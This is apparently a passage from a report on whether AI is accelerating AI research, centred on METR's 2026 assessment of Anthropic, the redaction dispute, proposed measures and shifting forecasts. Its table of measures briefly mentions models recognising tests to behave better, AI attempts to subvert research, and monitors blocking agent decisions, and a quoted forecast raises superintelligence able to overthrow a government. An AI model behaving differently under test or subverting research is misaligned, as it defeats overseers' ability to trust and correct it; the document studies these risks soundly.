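The index comes closer to measuring research than a count of code does, because it also covers the rest of the work. But the jump from 1% to 26% may exaggerate how much changed. If many tasks were just below the line between AL3 and AL4 in February, a small improvement could have moved them all across it.

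Extra work can also raise the percentage. Suppose people do 100 tasks and Claude leads 35 more that nobody would otherwise have done. Claude then leads 26% of the tasks, although people still do as many as before. Anthropic has plenty of such work. In April, Claude made more than 800 fixes to reduce a type of error, and the engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years. The fixes were useful because they made the errors a thousand times rarer, but Anthropic would probably never have had someone spend four years on them.

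Anthropic's own models rated the work, using Slack messages and other internal records. A model may overrate what another Claude model did, or give too much weight to an employee's enthusiastic message. The records might also change without the work changing, for instance if staff start mentioning Claude more often. Having people rate a random sample of the same tasks would show how large these errors are.

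### OpenAI's research intern

OpenAI said in September that it had built an automated research intern, which only has to do well-defined tasks under human direction. Fortune (2026) describes the company's next goal, for March 2028, as a system that could set its own research questions and run experiments with less supervision.

OpenAI reports that by mid-August, its median researcher used more than $600 of AI a day at public prices, and the top tenth more than $7,000. Agents worked 3.1 eight-hour days for each one worked by a human, about the same as one agent per researcher running around the clock. Researchers were also running more experiments than at any time since tracking began in January 2025. OpenAI warns that its computing power had also grown a lot, so agents may not account for all of the increase.

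How much researchers use agents is a poor guide to results, since an agent that goes in circles also uses up money and time. A better sign is that researchers at OpenAI seem to need less help from each other. They now post fewer questions in one of the main internal channels for technical support, and OpenAI knows of no other human-run channel that has taken over that traffic. One team stopped holding office hours for people with broken experiments. But high-level planning still makes up a minimal share of what the agents write.

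OpenAI also used an AI system to judge whether agents succeeded at real research tasks. Success rates generally rose between January and July, but more than half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range needed at least one human intervention. This is consistent with the claim about an intern, because interns need help too, but it limits how many agents a laboratory can use. If agents completed a million such tasks a day, and half needed a single ten-minute intervention, the laboratory would need more than 10,000 people working full-time to intervene.

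Ramez Naam, a futurist who doubts that an intelligence explosion is near, takes a harsher view of OpenAI's data and concludes that the agents' 80% time horizon on real research tasks has stayed near 15 minutes. Success rates still rose, which can happen if agents improve from 20% to 40% on long tasks but stay at 80% on 15-minute ones.

Agents can still be useful for tasks longer than their 80% horizon. If they failed one in five 15-minute steps at random and could never recover, they would complete only 7% of three-hour tasks. OpenAI estimated a 46% success rate for tasks of two to four hours. Agents must therefore recover from many of their mistakes, get help from people, or fail mostly on particular kinds of task. But a laboratory that wants to leave agents unsupervised needs them to be reliable, so Naam is right to look at the 80% horizon for that purpose.

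In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, Naam estimates that the feedback loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. Cunningham and colleagues' inputs imply that it would have to be about 1.8 times stronger, or 3.6 times if AI raises only labour and labour has a weight of one half. Naam admits that he could be wrong and that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI.

He also argued in September that AI progress showed no sign of speeding up, according to *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, an essay from November 2026. METR's finding that month of a twofold acceleration at Anthropic is evidence against this claim, but not against his argument that diminishing returns will make each further gain require more resources.

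### METR's objections to a staff survey

Anthropic had relied on much thinner evidence in its February 2026 risk report, where it argued that the risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research was very low. The model did so well on most of Anthropic's tests of autonomous work that the tests could no longer show its limits. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, Anthropic therefore relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees to argue that Opus 4.6 couldn't easily do the job of an entry-level researcher.

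METR reviewed this part of the report in May and judged that it didn't adequately support its conclusion. METR criticised the small sample, the wording of the survey and the coarse answer options, and cited its own research showing that people misjudge how much AI helps them. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no".

Sixteen people are too small a sample to rule out much. Even if Anthropic had picked them at random and all of them had said no, about one in six of their colleagues could still have disagreed. One employee who has seen the model do the job also knows more about what it can do than fifteen who haven't tried it, so a vote is an odd way to settle the question.

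METR's broader objection was that Anthropic had considered only full automation. AI could speed up research substantially before it replaced anybody, and that could be dangerous too. METR still agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low, based on evidence that appeared after the model's release. This included METR's own tests and the lack of any public report that the model had automated research in an important field.

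### Measures that would be harder to distort

Companies have reasons to push such figures in either direction. Chan and colleagues note that if people working with AI do much better than AI alone, this could undermine a company's marketing of its agents. If AI does better alone, that could alarm the public about unemployment or an uncontrollable intelligence explosion.

The table lists 14 proposed measures of how far companies have automated AI research and what effects this has, along with the main ways each measure could mislead.

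| Proposed measure | How hard it is to distort |
|---|---|
| AI scores on research tasks | Easy: a company can train on similar tasks or publish only good results |
| Trials comparing people, AI and teams of both | Harder, but the choice of tasks and people affects the result |
| Planned sabotage, to see if the company's checks catch it | Easy if the company chooses crude sabotage |
| Tests for misbehaviour | Easy: models can recognise a test and behave better |
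| Compute needed to reach a fixed score | Harder, if outsiders keep the test secret |
| Staff surveys | Easy: wording matters and people misjudge their own speed |
| AI's role in high-stakes decisions | Easy: it depends on what staff report and which decisions count |
| Researchers' time, recorded by software | Fairly hard, though somebody must decide what counts as research |
| Faults in work done by AI | Easy: a company that looks less finds fewer |
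| Attempts by AI to subvert research | Easy: weak monitoring lowers the count |
| Number and performance of researchers | Headcount is hard to fake, performance easier |
| How the company divides its compute | Fairly hard: computers keep logs, but people label the jobs |
| Compute's share of research spending | Hard: invoices and payrolls leave a record |
| What AI may do without approval | Easy to write down, harder to check in practice |

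Even the measures that are hardest to fake can be difficult to interpret. Suppose a company spends $1 billion on researchers and $2 billion on compute, so compute is 67% of the total. If it doubles its compute spending to train a larger model, that share rises to 80% even if it automates nothing new. Headcount is similarly hard to interpret, because a fast-growing company may hire more researchers even while AI takes over much of their work.

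Compute efficiency is more relevant to whether virtual engineers could speed up AI development. If this year's methods reach the same test score as last year's with half the compute, the software is twice as efficient on that test. A company would have trouble faking this gain on a secret test, but the result wouldn't show whether people or AI had found the improvement.

Records of researchers' time would help test Kwa's inference. Code and other work are hard to substitute for each other if Anthropic's researchers now spend 17% of their time coding, and easy to substitute if they spend 83%. Software that tracks this time would also record a lot about individual employees, so Chan and colleagues list privacy as a problem to solve first.

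Because each measure has weaknesses, they recommend using several together. For example, if AI took part in more of a company's important decisions while people found more faults in its work, that would be more worrying than either change alone.

Anthropic has started to publish a few related figures. Mint reports that automatic monitors checked more than a billion agent decisions in August and blocked one in 47,000. The number blocked depends on how strict the monitor is, so a rise could mean worse agents or a better monitor. In a sample week in July, about 6% of the compute for AI research and development went to safety work.

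Chan and colleagues suggest that companies could give sensitive figures to auditors or governments in confidence. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that Anthropic also plans to place outside evaluators inside the company, with access to its systems and data similar to what employees have. These evaluators could rate a sample of Anthropic's work themselves and compare their ratings with Claude's.

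## The outside assessment of Anthropic in 2026

METR worked inside Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026, separately from the embedded evaluators that the company promised during that time. METR wanted to know whether Anthropic's models were improving faster than before, and how much of any acceleration came from AI. It published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) on 5 November.

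METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. It called this estimate highly uncertain and would not have been surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI, but considered that number very uncertain too.

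### What METR saw and what it could publish

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the assessment took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people. The assessors interviewed about 15 employees and studied data on pretraining, reinforcement learning, training compute, headcount and spending on agents. Anthropic also showed them internal surveys, forecasts for a future model, and benchmark scores for unreleased models. It withheld a few things it considered too sensitive, and the interviews did not cover some topics.

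In exchange, Anthropic could remove any non-public information from the published report. METR could disclose that material had been removed, say whether its findings depended on that material, and state its main conclusions freely. According to Mowshowitz, METR sent Anthropic a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, along with much of the analysis of possible bottlenecks.

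Outsiders can therefore examine the benchmark trend, but they must take much of the rest on trust. METR says the public must rely on its judgement far more than is ideal. Its researchers also disagreed with each other. The twofold estimate is the view of most of those who worked on the project, according to uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, which carries a German translation of METR's summary.

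There are some reasons to trust METR's judgement. It takes no payment for risk assessments, according to its *Featured Research* page, although AI companies give it access and free tokens. Mowshowitz also writes that the team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and that Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. But METR needs Anthropic's cooperation for future assessments. Chan and Huamani report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that Anthropic was also about to sell shares to the public for the first time. Evidence of fast progress might appeal to investors.

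### How the benchmark trend gives a figure of 1.9

The main public evidence is the AECI, Anthropic's internal capabilities index. Suppose the scores of a company's models rise along a straight line, and the line then becomes steeper. A simple formula for this is

$$\text{AECI}(t) = a + bt + c\,\max(0,\ t - t_0)$$

Here t is the date in years and t₀ is the date of the bend, in this case October 2025. The score rises by b points a year before the bend and by b + c points a year after it, so the acceleration is (b + c)/b.

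METR estimated that the later slope was 1.9 times the earlier one, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), a series of posts on the forum LessWrong, uses a later slope of about 29 points a year, which implies an earlier slope of about 15. In the year to October 2026, Anthropic's models gained about as much as in the two years before.

A single year of models provides little data for estimating a slope, and the result can depend heavily on the choice of t₀. In April 2026, when Mythos Preview was the newest model, Anthropic fitted its own trend and got a ratio of 1.86 with the bend at Opus 4.5 and 4.28 with the bend at Opus 4.6, which had come out only two months before Mythos Preview. By October there were more models, so the estimate depended less on one score.

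The earlier slope matters just as much, because METR divides by it. If Anthropic's underlying pace before October 2025 was 20 points a year, the same recent progress would be an acceleration of only 1.45 times. METR lists an unusually slow early period as one reason it might be overestimating the acceleration.

Data from other companies lend some support to this worry. When METR included models from all developers, its estimate of the acceleration fell to 1.4, according to Bot Mutiny. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier figures may have understated its progress, which would mean its true acceleration is smaller than 1.9. Alternatively, Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do, so the other companies' scores don't reliably indicate its progress. Across METR's other choices of method, the estimate ranged from 1.1, which is almost no acceleration, to 2.9.

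### What the unreleased models changed

Anthropic's system card for Haiku 5.5, a small model, had given an acceleration of 1.7. (A system card is the technical document a company publishes with a new model.) METR got a higher figure because it included unreleased Anthropic models, Infobae reports.

Three of the models, code-named Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, finished training between July and October 2026, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* Model 4 scored 178.6 on the AECI, compared with 174.5 for Opus 5.5 and 172.5 for Mythos 5.1, according to 新智元's Chinese news report *Anthropic最强Model 4首次曝光！RSI狂飙2倍速* (2026). At a rate of progress of 29 points a year, Model 4's 4.1-point lead over Opus 5.5 equals about seven weeks.

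The difference between 1.7 and 1.9 comes to only about three points over the year, so a small bias could produce it. The only other unreleased model on METR's list dates from 2022. If Anthropic's unreleased models were always about three points better than its released ones, adding them only at the end of the series would make the line steeper even if progress had not sped up.

Some of the new scores are also weaker evidence about the trend than they seem. Model 2 and an early version of Model 3 have the same dates as public models, and dprkay takes this to mean that Anthropic made each pair from the same pretrained model, in which case the scores within a pair are not independent evidence.

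Still, the unreleased models make it much less likely that Anthropic made a single jump with Mythos Preview and otherwise kept to its old pace. Mowshowitz acknowledges that one could argue for this rival explanation from the public models alone. Anthropic's spring results fitted it well, since Mythos Preview was 5.8 points above the old trend and Opus 4.7, released soon afterwards, was only 1.0 point above it.

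The later scores are too high for a jump alone to explain, but a jump could explain part of the rise. dprkay found that the data fit a one-time jump at Mythos, with Anthropic improving 1.63 times as fast since then as it did before. A faster rate without a jump fits the past year about equally well, but it implies a gain of roughly 29 points over the next year, compared with 25 if there was a jump.

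### What Anthropic had said before

Anthropic's public Risk Report of August 2026 described the speed-up from AI as significant, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR also read a private version that was less definite, with a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall."

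METR used data in the private version to calculate the acceleration from one of Anthropic's main indicators, and got 1.97. It thought "roughly two" would have been more informative than Anthropic's "less than two". That seems right, because although the public wording was defensible, readers would hardly have guessed that Anthropic thought it might already be wrong.

In September, the system card for Opus 5.5 put the speed-up at 1.5 or more, according to Mowshowitz, so Anthropic still did not claim a doubling. The Haiku card later gave 1.7, and METR estimated 1.9. The September figure was only a lower bound, and the later estimates cover mostly the same period since late 2025, with a few more models at the end, so the higher numbers don't mean that Anthropic's progress sped up by a quarter in six weeks.

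### Whether AI caused the acceleration

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. That was the most obvious alternative explanation, since larger training runs normally produce better models. METR's conclusion does not by itself rule out a larger staff, more compute for experiments or a better training method.

METR's figure of 80% applies to the acceleration, not to all of Anthropic's progress. If Anthropic is now progressing twice as fast as before and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, its pace without that extra help would be 1.2 times the old one. The extra help would then be making progress about 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. This estimate excludes whatever help AI was already giving before October 2025.

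The people METR interviewed said that AI speeds up research mainly by assisting researchers and rarely by contributing on its own. METR saw some signs that fully autonomous work would soon play a larger role. Apart from the interviews and surveys, the public has little evidence by which to judge the 80% figure.

METR also thinks causes other than AI probably played a large role in the acceleration of late 2025. After the report came out, a pseudonymous writer suggested one in a post added to *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), the use of large-scale reinforcement learning to train models to reason before answering. OpenAI's scores on the public ECI began to rise about twice as fast in 2024, around the time it introduced models trained this way. Anthropic's scores sped up by a similar factor, but not until late 2025. According to nostalgebraist, that change is visible in the public index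 without any unreleased models.

So each company sped up once. Nobody credited OpenAI's acceleration to coding agents, because the agents of 2024 weren't good enough. Nostalgebraist asks why the new training method, if it explains OpenAI's acceleration, shouldn't also explain Anthropic's a year later.

This objection is strongest for the start of the acceleration, where METR largely agrees. The disagreement is about what has kept the pace up since. For METR's account to be right, the other causes must have faded at about the same rate as AI's contribution grew, or the trend would not have stayed so straight. That is possible, but it would be a coincidence. According to nostalgebraist, OpenAI's faster pace has also stayed roughly constant since 2024, so a new training method may keep a company progressing faster for a long time.

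OpenAI provides a partial test of whether agents caused most of Anthropic's acceleration. Its researchers also use agents heavily, so if agents were the main cause, one would expect OpenAI to have sped up a second time in 2026. nostalgebraist sees only one change of pace there. But the public data are noisy and exclude OpenAI's unreleased models, and METR found some of Anthropic's acceleration in Anthropic's own unreleased models.

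Anthropic's fast progress in late 2025 may also have come partly from catching up, since a company that is behind can copy methods that others have shown to work. This explains the most recent months less well, because Anthropic's models were at the frontier by then.

### From faster progress to faster research

METR had thought a large acceleration unlikely because diminishing returns and the dependence on compute mean that other inputs would have to grow remarkably, according to its summary as quoted by uncutnews.ch. Doubling overall progress could therefore require much more than doubling researchers' output.

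A rough calculation shows how much more:

1. Assume, as Forethought did, that half of AI progress used to come from more compute and half from better software.
2. If the compute half continues at its old rate, software progress must become three times as fast to double the total.
3. If research labour has a weight of one half and an elasticity of substitution of 1 with research compute, and research compute stays the same, labour must rise by a factor of 3², or 9.

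By this reasoning, a twofold acceleration means researchers get nearly ten times as much done. But this calculation attributes the whole acceleration to AI. If other causes alone would have raised the total to 1.2 times the old pace, as METR's 80% implies, they would have made software progress 1.4 times as fast. AI then has to raise it from 1.4 to 3, which requires an uplift of about 4.6.

Anthropic's staff gave an even larger number. In informal polls on Slack, the company's messaging system, users of its best internal model said on average that they were around 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, The Indian Express reports. That was double what staff had said about Mythos 5 a few months earlier. Before that, the typical answers were twofold for Opus 4.6 and fourfold for Mythos Preview, according to Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*

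METR called the 12-fold figure very weak evidence. Staff had put little effort into their answers, and individual gains don't necessarily speed up the whole company by the same amount. People are also finding it harder to imagine their job without AI, and a researcher who has used agents every day for a year may have no clear idea how long the work would take by hand.

METR did find the interviews and surveys consistent with AI doubling the pace of progress, but widely different answers would also have been consistent with it. In the calculation above, an uplift of 4 would make overall progress 1.5 times as fast, and an uplift of 12 would make it 2.2 times as fast. Staff could be overestimating their productivity threefold and their answers would still fit METR's range.

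The growth in self-reported uplift is harder to reconcile with the benchmarks. If uplift rose from 2 to 12 between Opus 4.6 and October, the same calculation implies that overall progress went from 1.2 to 2.2 times the old pace within 2026. The AECI should then have curved sharply upwards during the year, but a straight line has fit it fairly well since October 2025. Either the self-reports became more inflated, or much of the extra work achieved little, perhaps because of diminishing returns. METR mentions signs that some growth rates have risen further, so the AECI may still curve upwards.

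### Well-specified tasks and possible bottlenecks

The AECI mostly reflects tasks that a computer or a language model can grade. Progress on messier work may be slower, so METR says it could also be overestimating the acceleration for this reason. METR's own tests, published two weeks later, suggest the same, because models did much worse on the tasks that called for judgement.

The bias could also be in the other direction. METR says that growth in the AECI has sometimes understated growth in real-world effects. A model that needs correcting once a day instead of once an hour is far more useful to a laboratory, even if its benchmark scores are only a little higher.

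METR found no significant bottleneck in algorithms, training compute, compute for experiments or data that would prevent further progress in the next 12 months. If it is right, the shortage of research compute that many economists expect to hold back automated research has not yet stopped Anthropic. But METR changed its view of the bottlenecks several times as it saw more data, and it has little confidence in its conclusion. A bottleneck can also slow progress without preventing it. For example, Anthropic might be going twice as fast when it could go five times as fast with unlimited chips for experiments.

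### The "dramatic acceleration" threshold

A factor of two matters because of a threshold in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for dealing with dangerous capabilities. The threshold concerns models that can cause a "dramatic acceleration" of AI progress. The 2025 version of the policy defined this as fitting two years of progress at the 2018 to 2024 average rate into one year.

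METR published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) on the same day as the main assessment. METR agreed with Anthropic that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

Ajeya Cotra, another METR researcher, went further in a comment quoted by Mowshowitz. She said that, from her reading of the assessment and the policy, Anthropic seemed to have already crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold.

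The published numbers can't settle this, because the confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 includes values both below and above two. The answer also depends on what has to double. If it is how much progress Anthropic made in a year, METR's central estimate is right at two. If it is how much faster AI alone makes that progress, then 80% of a twofold acceleration gives about 1.7, which is below two. That figure leaves out AI's earlier help, which would raise it.

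METR compared Anthropic's recent pace with its pace since 2024, whereas the 2025 policy referred to the years before. A company can pass one test and fail the other if its pace changed between those periods.

### The dispute over the redactions

Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied to METR's report the day it came out. He is the company's responsible scaling officer, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*. He wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own and that AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, though it was hard to say exactly how much.

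McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. In his full statement, reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he gave two reasons for them: details of what drives the speed-up are commercially sensitive, and publishing them could show other companies how to go faster, which would worsen the risks that worry METR.

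The second reason is serious, especially if a few specific methods account for much of the gain, but it applies more to some information than to the rest. A description of a new training technique could certainly help a competitor. It is less clear that a summary of how METR arrived at 80% would help much, although METR says some redactions are hard even to describe without revealing what they hide.

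The argument also applies only to publishing the evidence, not to showing it to a government. The journalist Kelsey Piper has suggested that Congress subpoena Anthropic, and Mowshowitz thinks it should ask for the full report. Officials could then check METR's reasoning without informing Anthropic's competitors. The August Risk Report gives them some reason to want the private version, since the public one left out how close to two Anthropic thought it might be.

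McCandlish said that Anthropic would publish its own analysis of its pace "in the coming weeks", including where it stands against the Responsible Scaling Policy. That analysis would not be independent, but Anthropic knows what it removed from METR's report and could release more of it. The most useful addition would be AECI scores for unreleased models from 2024 and 2025, if there were any. Anyone could then check whether the rise from 1.7 to 1.9 comes from faster progress or from including unreleased models only at the end.

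## Forecasts and expert opinion

METR published its finding about Anthropic on 5 November 2026, and forecasters were revising their estimates within a week. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* on 10 November that AI would probably be able to take over AI research during 2027. Eli Lifland's previous estimate was around 2030. A more sceptical researcher still put full automation at 2040. Forecasters often predict different milestones, so some of this disagreement is about definitions.

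### How the AI Futures Project reaches its dates

Lifland and his co-authors work at the AI Futures Project, the group behind the AI 2027 scenario. They forecast three main milestones on the way to superintelligence:

- Automated Coder: an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering.
- Superhuman AI Researcher: a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than have the world's best human researchers without any AI.
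- Top-Expert-Dominating AI: AI is at least as good as the top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

The first two milestones compare AI alone with people alone, so a company could reach either and still have good reason to keep its staff. An Automated Coder would make the argument's first premise true of engineers, and a Superhuman AI Researcher would make it true of researchers.

The group first used METR's time horizons to forecast when the Automated Coder would arrive. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo guessed that an Automated Coder would need an 80% time horizon of one year of work, and that the horizon was doubling every four months. Claude Opus 4.6 had an 80% horizon of about one hour. A year of work is about 2,000 hours, which is 11 doublings more, so the horizon would reach one year in late 2029 if the doubling time stayed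 constant. Kokotajlo's own median was mid-2028, so the doubling time must get shorter in his model. Forecasters disagree about how much it will shorten, and they don't know what horizon an Automated Coder needs or whether any finite horizon would be enough.

In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, added two more methods. The one they trust most extrapolates coding uplift, meaning the uplift for a laboratory's software engineers alone. An uplift of 1 means that AI doesn't help at all, so they assume that the amount above 1 grows exponentially:

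$$U(t) = 1 + (U_0 - 1)\,2^{t/d}$$

Kokotajlo put today's uplift at 2 and guessed that an Automated Coder would correspond to an uplift of 20. He also estimated that the amount of uplift above 1 doubles every five months. Growing from 1 to 19 takes just over four doublings, or 21 months, so the Automated Coder would arrive in May 2028.

The date depends heavily on inputs that nobody has measured well. The same formula would give May 2029 if today's uplift were 1.2, the higher figure from METR's second developer trial, or November 2027 if the doubling time were 3.5 months.

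The doubling time comes mainly from surveys of Anthropic's staff, whose estimates of their uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months. The amount above 1 doubled about every two months. Part of that rise came from Mythos Preview, which was unusually far ahead of the earlier trend, and correcting for this gives a doubling time of 3.5 months. Kokotajlo lengthened it to five months out of respect for colleagues who thought growth was slower. Lifland and colleagues argue that exaggeration by staff wouldn't affect the doubling time much unless the exaggeration was growing. The staff's later answers imply that Anthropic's benchmark scores should have risen faster during 2026 than before, but they didn't, so the exaggeration may have been growing.

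The other new method uses revenue. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* reports that the leading AI company's revenue has grown tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. It extends that relationship and includes a guess at how much a company would be earning when it first had an Automated Coder. Revenue is easy to measure, but it also depends on profit margins and on how many chips a company uses to serve its customers.

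Kokotajlo was struck that all three methods gave him nearly the same date. The agreement is less impressive than it sounds, because he chose the inputs to all three and already had a view about the answer. The authors say they tried not to look at the results while choosing, but accept that they may have been unconsciously biased. All three methods also rely on the same model of how quickly AI capabilities will grow, so an error in that model would move all the dates together.

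### How the dates moved

The table shows each forecaster's median date for an Automated Coder.

| Forecast made | Kokotajlo | Lifland | Halstead |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | late 2029 | early 2032 | |
| April 2026 | mid-2028 | mid-2030 | |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 | January 2029 |

The medians don't show how uncertain these forecasts are. In August, Lifland thought there was a 10% chance of an Automated Coder by June 2027 and a 10% chance that it would arrive after October 2070.

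In December, *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) put full coding automation three to five years later than the group's previous model had, largely because the group had become less optimistic about how much AI would speed up research before fully automating it. The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’, expert warns* reported the change as a delay, with superintelligence now forecast for 2034. METR's finding in November was evidence against the assumption that had pushed the dates back.

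The AI Futures Project interprets METR's figures as implying that AI was making Anthropic's progress 1.7 times as fast. Even in Kokotajlo's version of the August model, the most aggressive of the three, a speed-up that large by November had less than a 4% chance. The November update therefore tried several new methods, which put the arrival of the Superhuman AI Researcher between February 2027 and mid-2028. The mid-2028 date comes from extending the staff's own estimates of their uplift. Extending the automation levels Anthropic published in September gives late 2027.

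To get the earliest date, February 2027, Lifland and colleagues kept only the runs of their model in which AI was already speeding up progress 1.7 times in November 2026. This treats METR's estimate as exact, although METR would not have been surprised by a total acceleration of only 1.3. If a forecaster believed the 4%, and METR's report was ten times as likely with such a speed-up as without one, the forecaster should raise the probability to about 30%. Lifland and colleagues went much further because they concluded that the model had been wrong. That may be right, but they haven't settled on what was wrong with it, and they say they published quickly and may have made mistakes.

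They now all think a Superhuman AI Researcher will probably arrive in 2027, and give a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will exist before 2028. Zvi Mowshowitz agrees with the direction of this shift but puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher arriving in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. He worries that some people are overreacting to METR's report after ignoring months of similar evidence from AI companies.

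### The comparison with mathematics

Paul Christiano reached a similar view in three public lectures in Toronto, starting on 9 November. He predicts much faster gains in AI capabilities within a year or two, as AI begins to automate AI research (Christiano and Wiblin). Christiano helped invent reinforcement learning from human feedback, the training method behind modern chatbots, and later led safety work at the American government's main AI agency. He now sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, but was speaking for himself.

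Some of his evidence comes from a benchmark of jobs that companies had given to freelancers, each taking about ten hours. Infobae's *Un miembro del directorio de OpenAI advirtió de un riesgo alto* (2026) reports that, by his account, AI systems did fewer than 2% of these jobs acceptably a year ago and now do around 40%. This suggests the recent gains go beyond coding. But a freelancer, like a model on METR's tasks, usually gets a clear brief and doesn't have to decide what is worth doing.

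Christiano relies more on the example of mathematics, where he said AI had produced more progress in October than the whole field had made in the previous decade. He asked what would happen if the same occurred in machine learning. He acknowledged that machine learning is messier and needs more computing power, according to BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026). But it also attracts more money and attention, because automating AI research is a major goal for AI companies. He saw no evidence that progress would slow in the next four years.

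The comparison is weakest where results are hard to check. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *AI #196* that Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpoge have proved the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous open problems in mathematics. The first version of the proof ran to 17.4 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check each step, so nobody has to read the whole proof to trust it. A new training method can't be checked this way, and a laboratory has to use chips and time to find out whether it works.

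Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* estimates that AI's 50% time horizon is about 20 times longer on software tasks that are cheap and easy to check than on METR's tasks, and two or three times shorter on tasks picked at random from inside AI companies. By those figures, a model with a ten-hour horizon on METR's suite would have a horizon of about 200 hours on easily checked work but only three to five hours on typical company work. The author had expected the first gap to be only fourfold. The mathematical results are therefore most informative about the parts of AI research that a computer can score, such as making training code faster.

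Christiano said he had raised his estimate of the chance of sustained acceleration from 50% to about two-thirds over two months, though he called his data low-confidence. He told Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, that if nobody slowed down, there was a one in three chance of superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government within a year. He describes such numbers as subjective opinions and has no formal model behind them.

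The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel has changed his mind too. Earlier this year he would have said superintelligence was most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) now expects it by 2030, and thinks AI as good as the best human AI researchers could be only months away. Patel, Christiano and the AI Futures Project are not three separate confirmations, because all of them cite METR's finding, and Thomas Larsen, a co-author of AI 2027, helped Patel research his essay.

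### The case for a longer wait

Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, argued in July that no laboratory achievement would suddenly put everyone out of work. In *What will be left for us to work on?* (AI as Normal Technology, 2026), he divides the spread of AI into four stages: better models, products built on them, early adoption, and the reorganisation of work. He expects the last stage to take decades, and says it has hardly begun even in software engineering.

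His main example is electricity. Factories once ran on a large steam engine that drove every machine through belts and gears. Simply replacing the steam engine with an electric one didn't work well. The large gains came about 40 years later, after owners had rearranged the whole factory to use power wherever they needed it and changed how they trained and hired workers. By the same reasoning, a company that adds AI agents to an organisation built for people may gain little until it reorganises.

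This argument is strong for the wider economy but weaker for AI laboratories, which build the tools themselves and have been changing how they work from month to month. Laboratories still face a version of the problem, since Anthropic found that human code review had become its new bottleneck. But a laboratory can redesign its review process much faster than a country can rebuild its factories. Narayanan makes an exception for recursive self-improvement, which he takes seriously, though it does not worry him much. He could be right about jobs even if AI research sped up a great deal.

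Ege Erdil, an AI researcher, forecast slower progress after METR's finding came out. In a debate with Kokotajlo on 27 November, he gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029, while Kokotajlo put the chance above 50%. Patel (2026) reports in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* that Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040. The two agreed that the gap between 20% and 50% isn't huge, and that either number is high enough to require a serious plan.

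The best current evidence for the slower view comes from company data. Naam notes that between June and October the 80% time horizon on OpenAI's own research tasks grew much more slowly than AI 2027 or an extension of METR's chart would predict. He finds a similar gap in data from Google. Slowing revenue growth may also support the slower view. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (2026), Patel discussed why revenue growth was slowing if AI progress had doubled.

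### Laboratory staff and academics

In August and September 2025, Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers about where automated AI research might lead (*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, 2026). Seven worked at leading AI companies, four had left such companies, nine were academics, and the rest came from other firms and non-profits.

Seventeen researchers described much the same path, in which AI first becomes very good at coding, then works with less and less supervision, and eventually does research. All but two were comfortable discussing an intelligence explosion as a natural consequence, though they disagreed widely about when it would happen and how fast it would go. Their willingness to discuss an explosion doesn't mean they predicted one. In 16 interviews, researchers also raised technical limits that might prevent explosive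 growth, most often compute, which came up in 11. Fifteen researchers distinguished between having good ideas and carrying them out, and often expected having the ideas to be harder for AI.

Laboratory researchers mostly saw a clear path through gradual improvements, while academics were more likely to see obstacles that would require a conceptual breakthrough. But one professor saw nothing to stop AI from doing a PhD student's work. A PhD student doubted that language models could come up with ideas that transform a field, because even experts can't recognise such ideas in advance.

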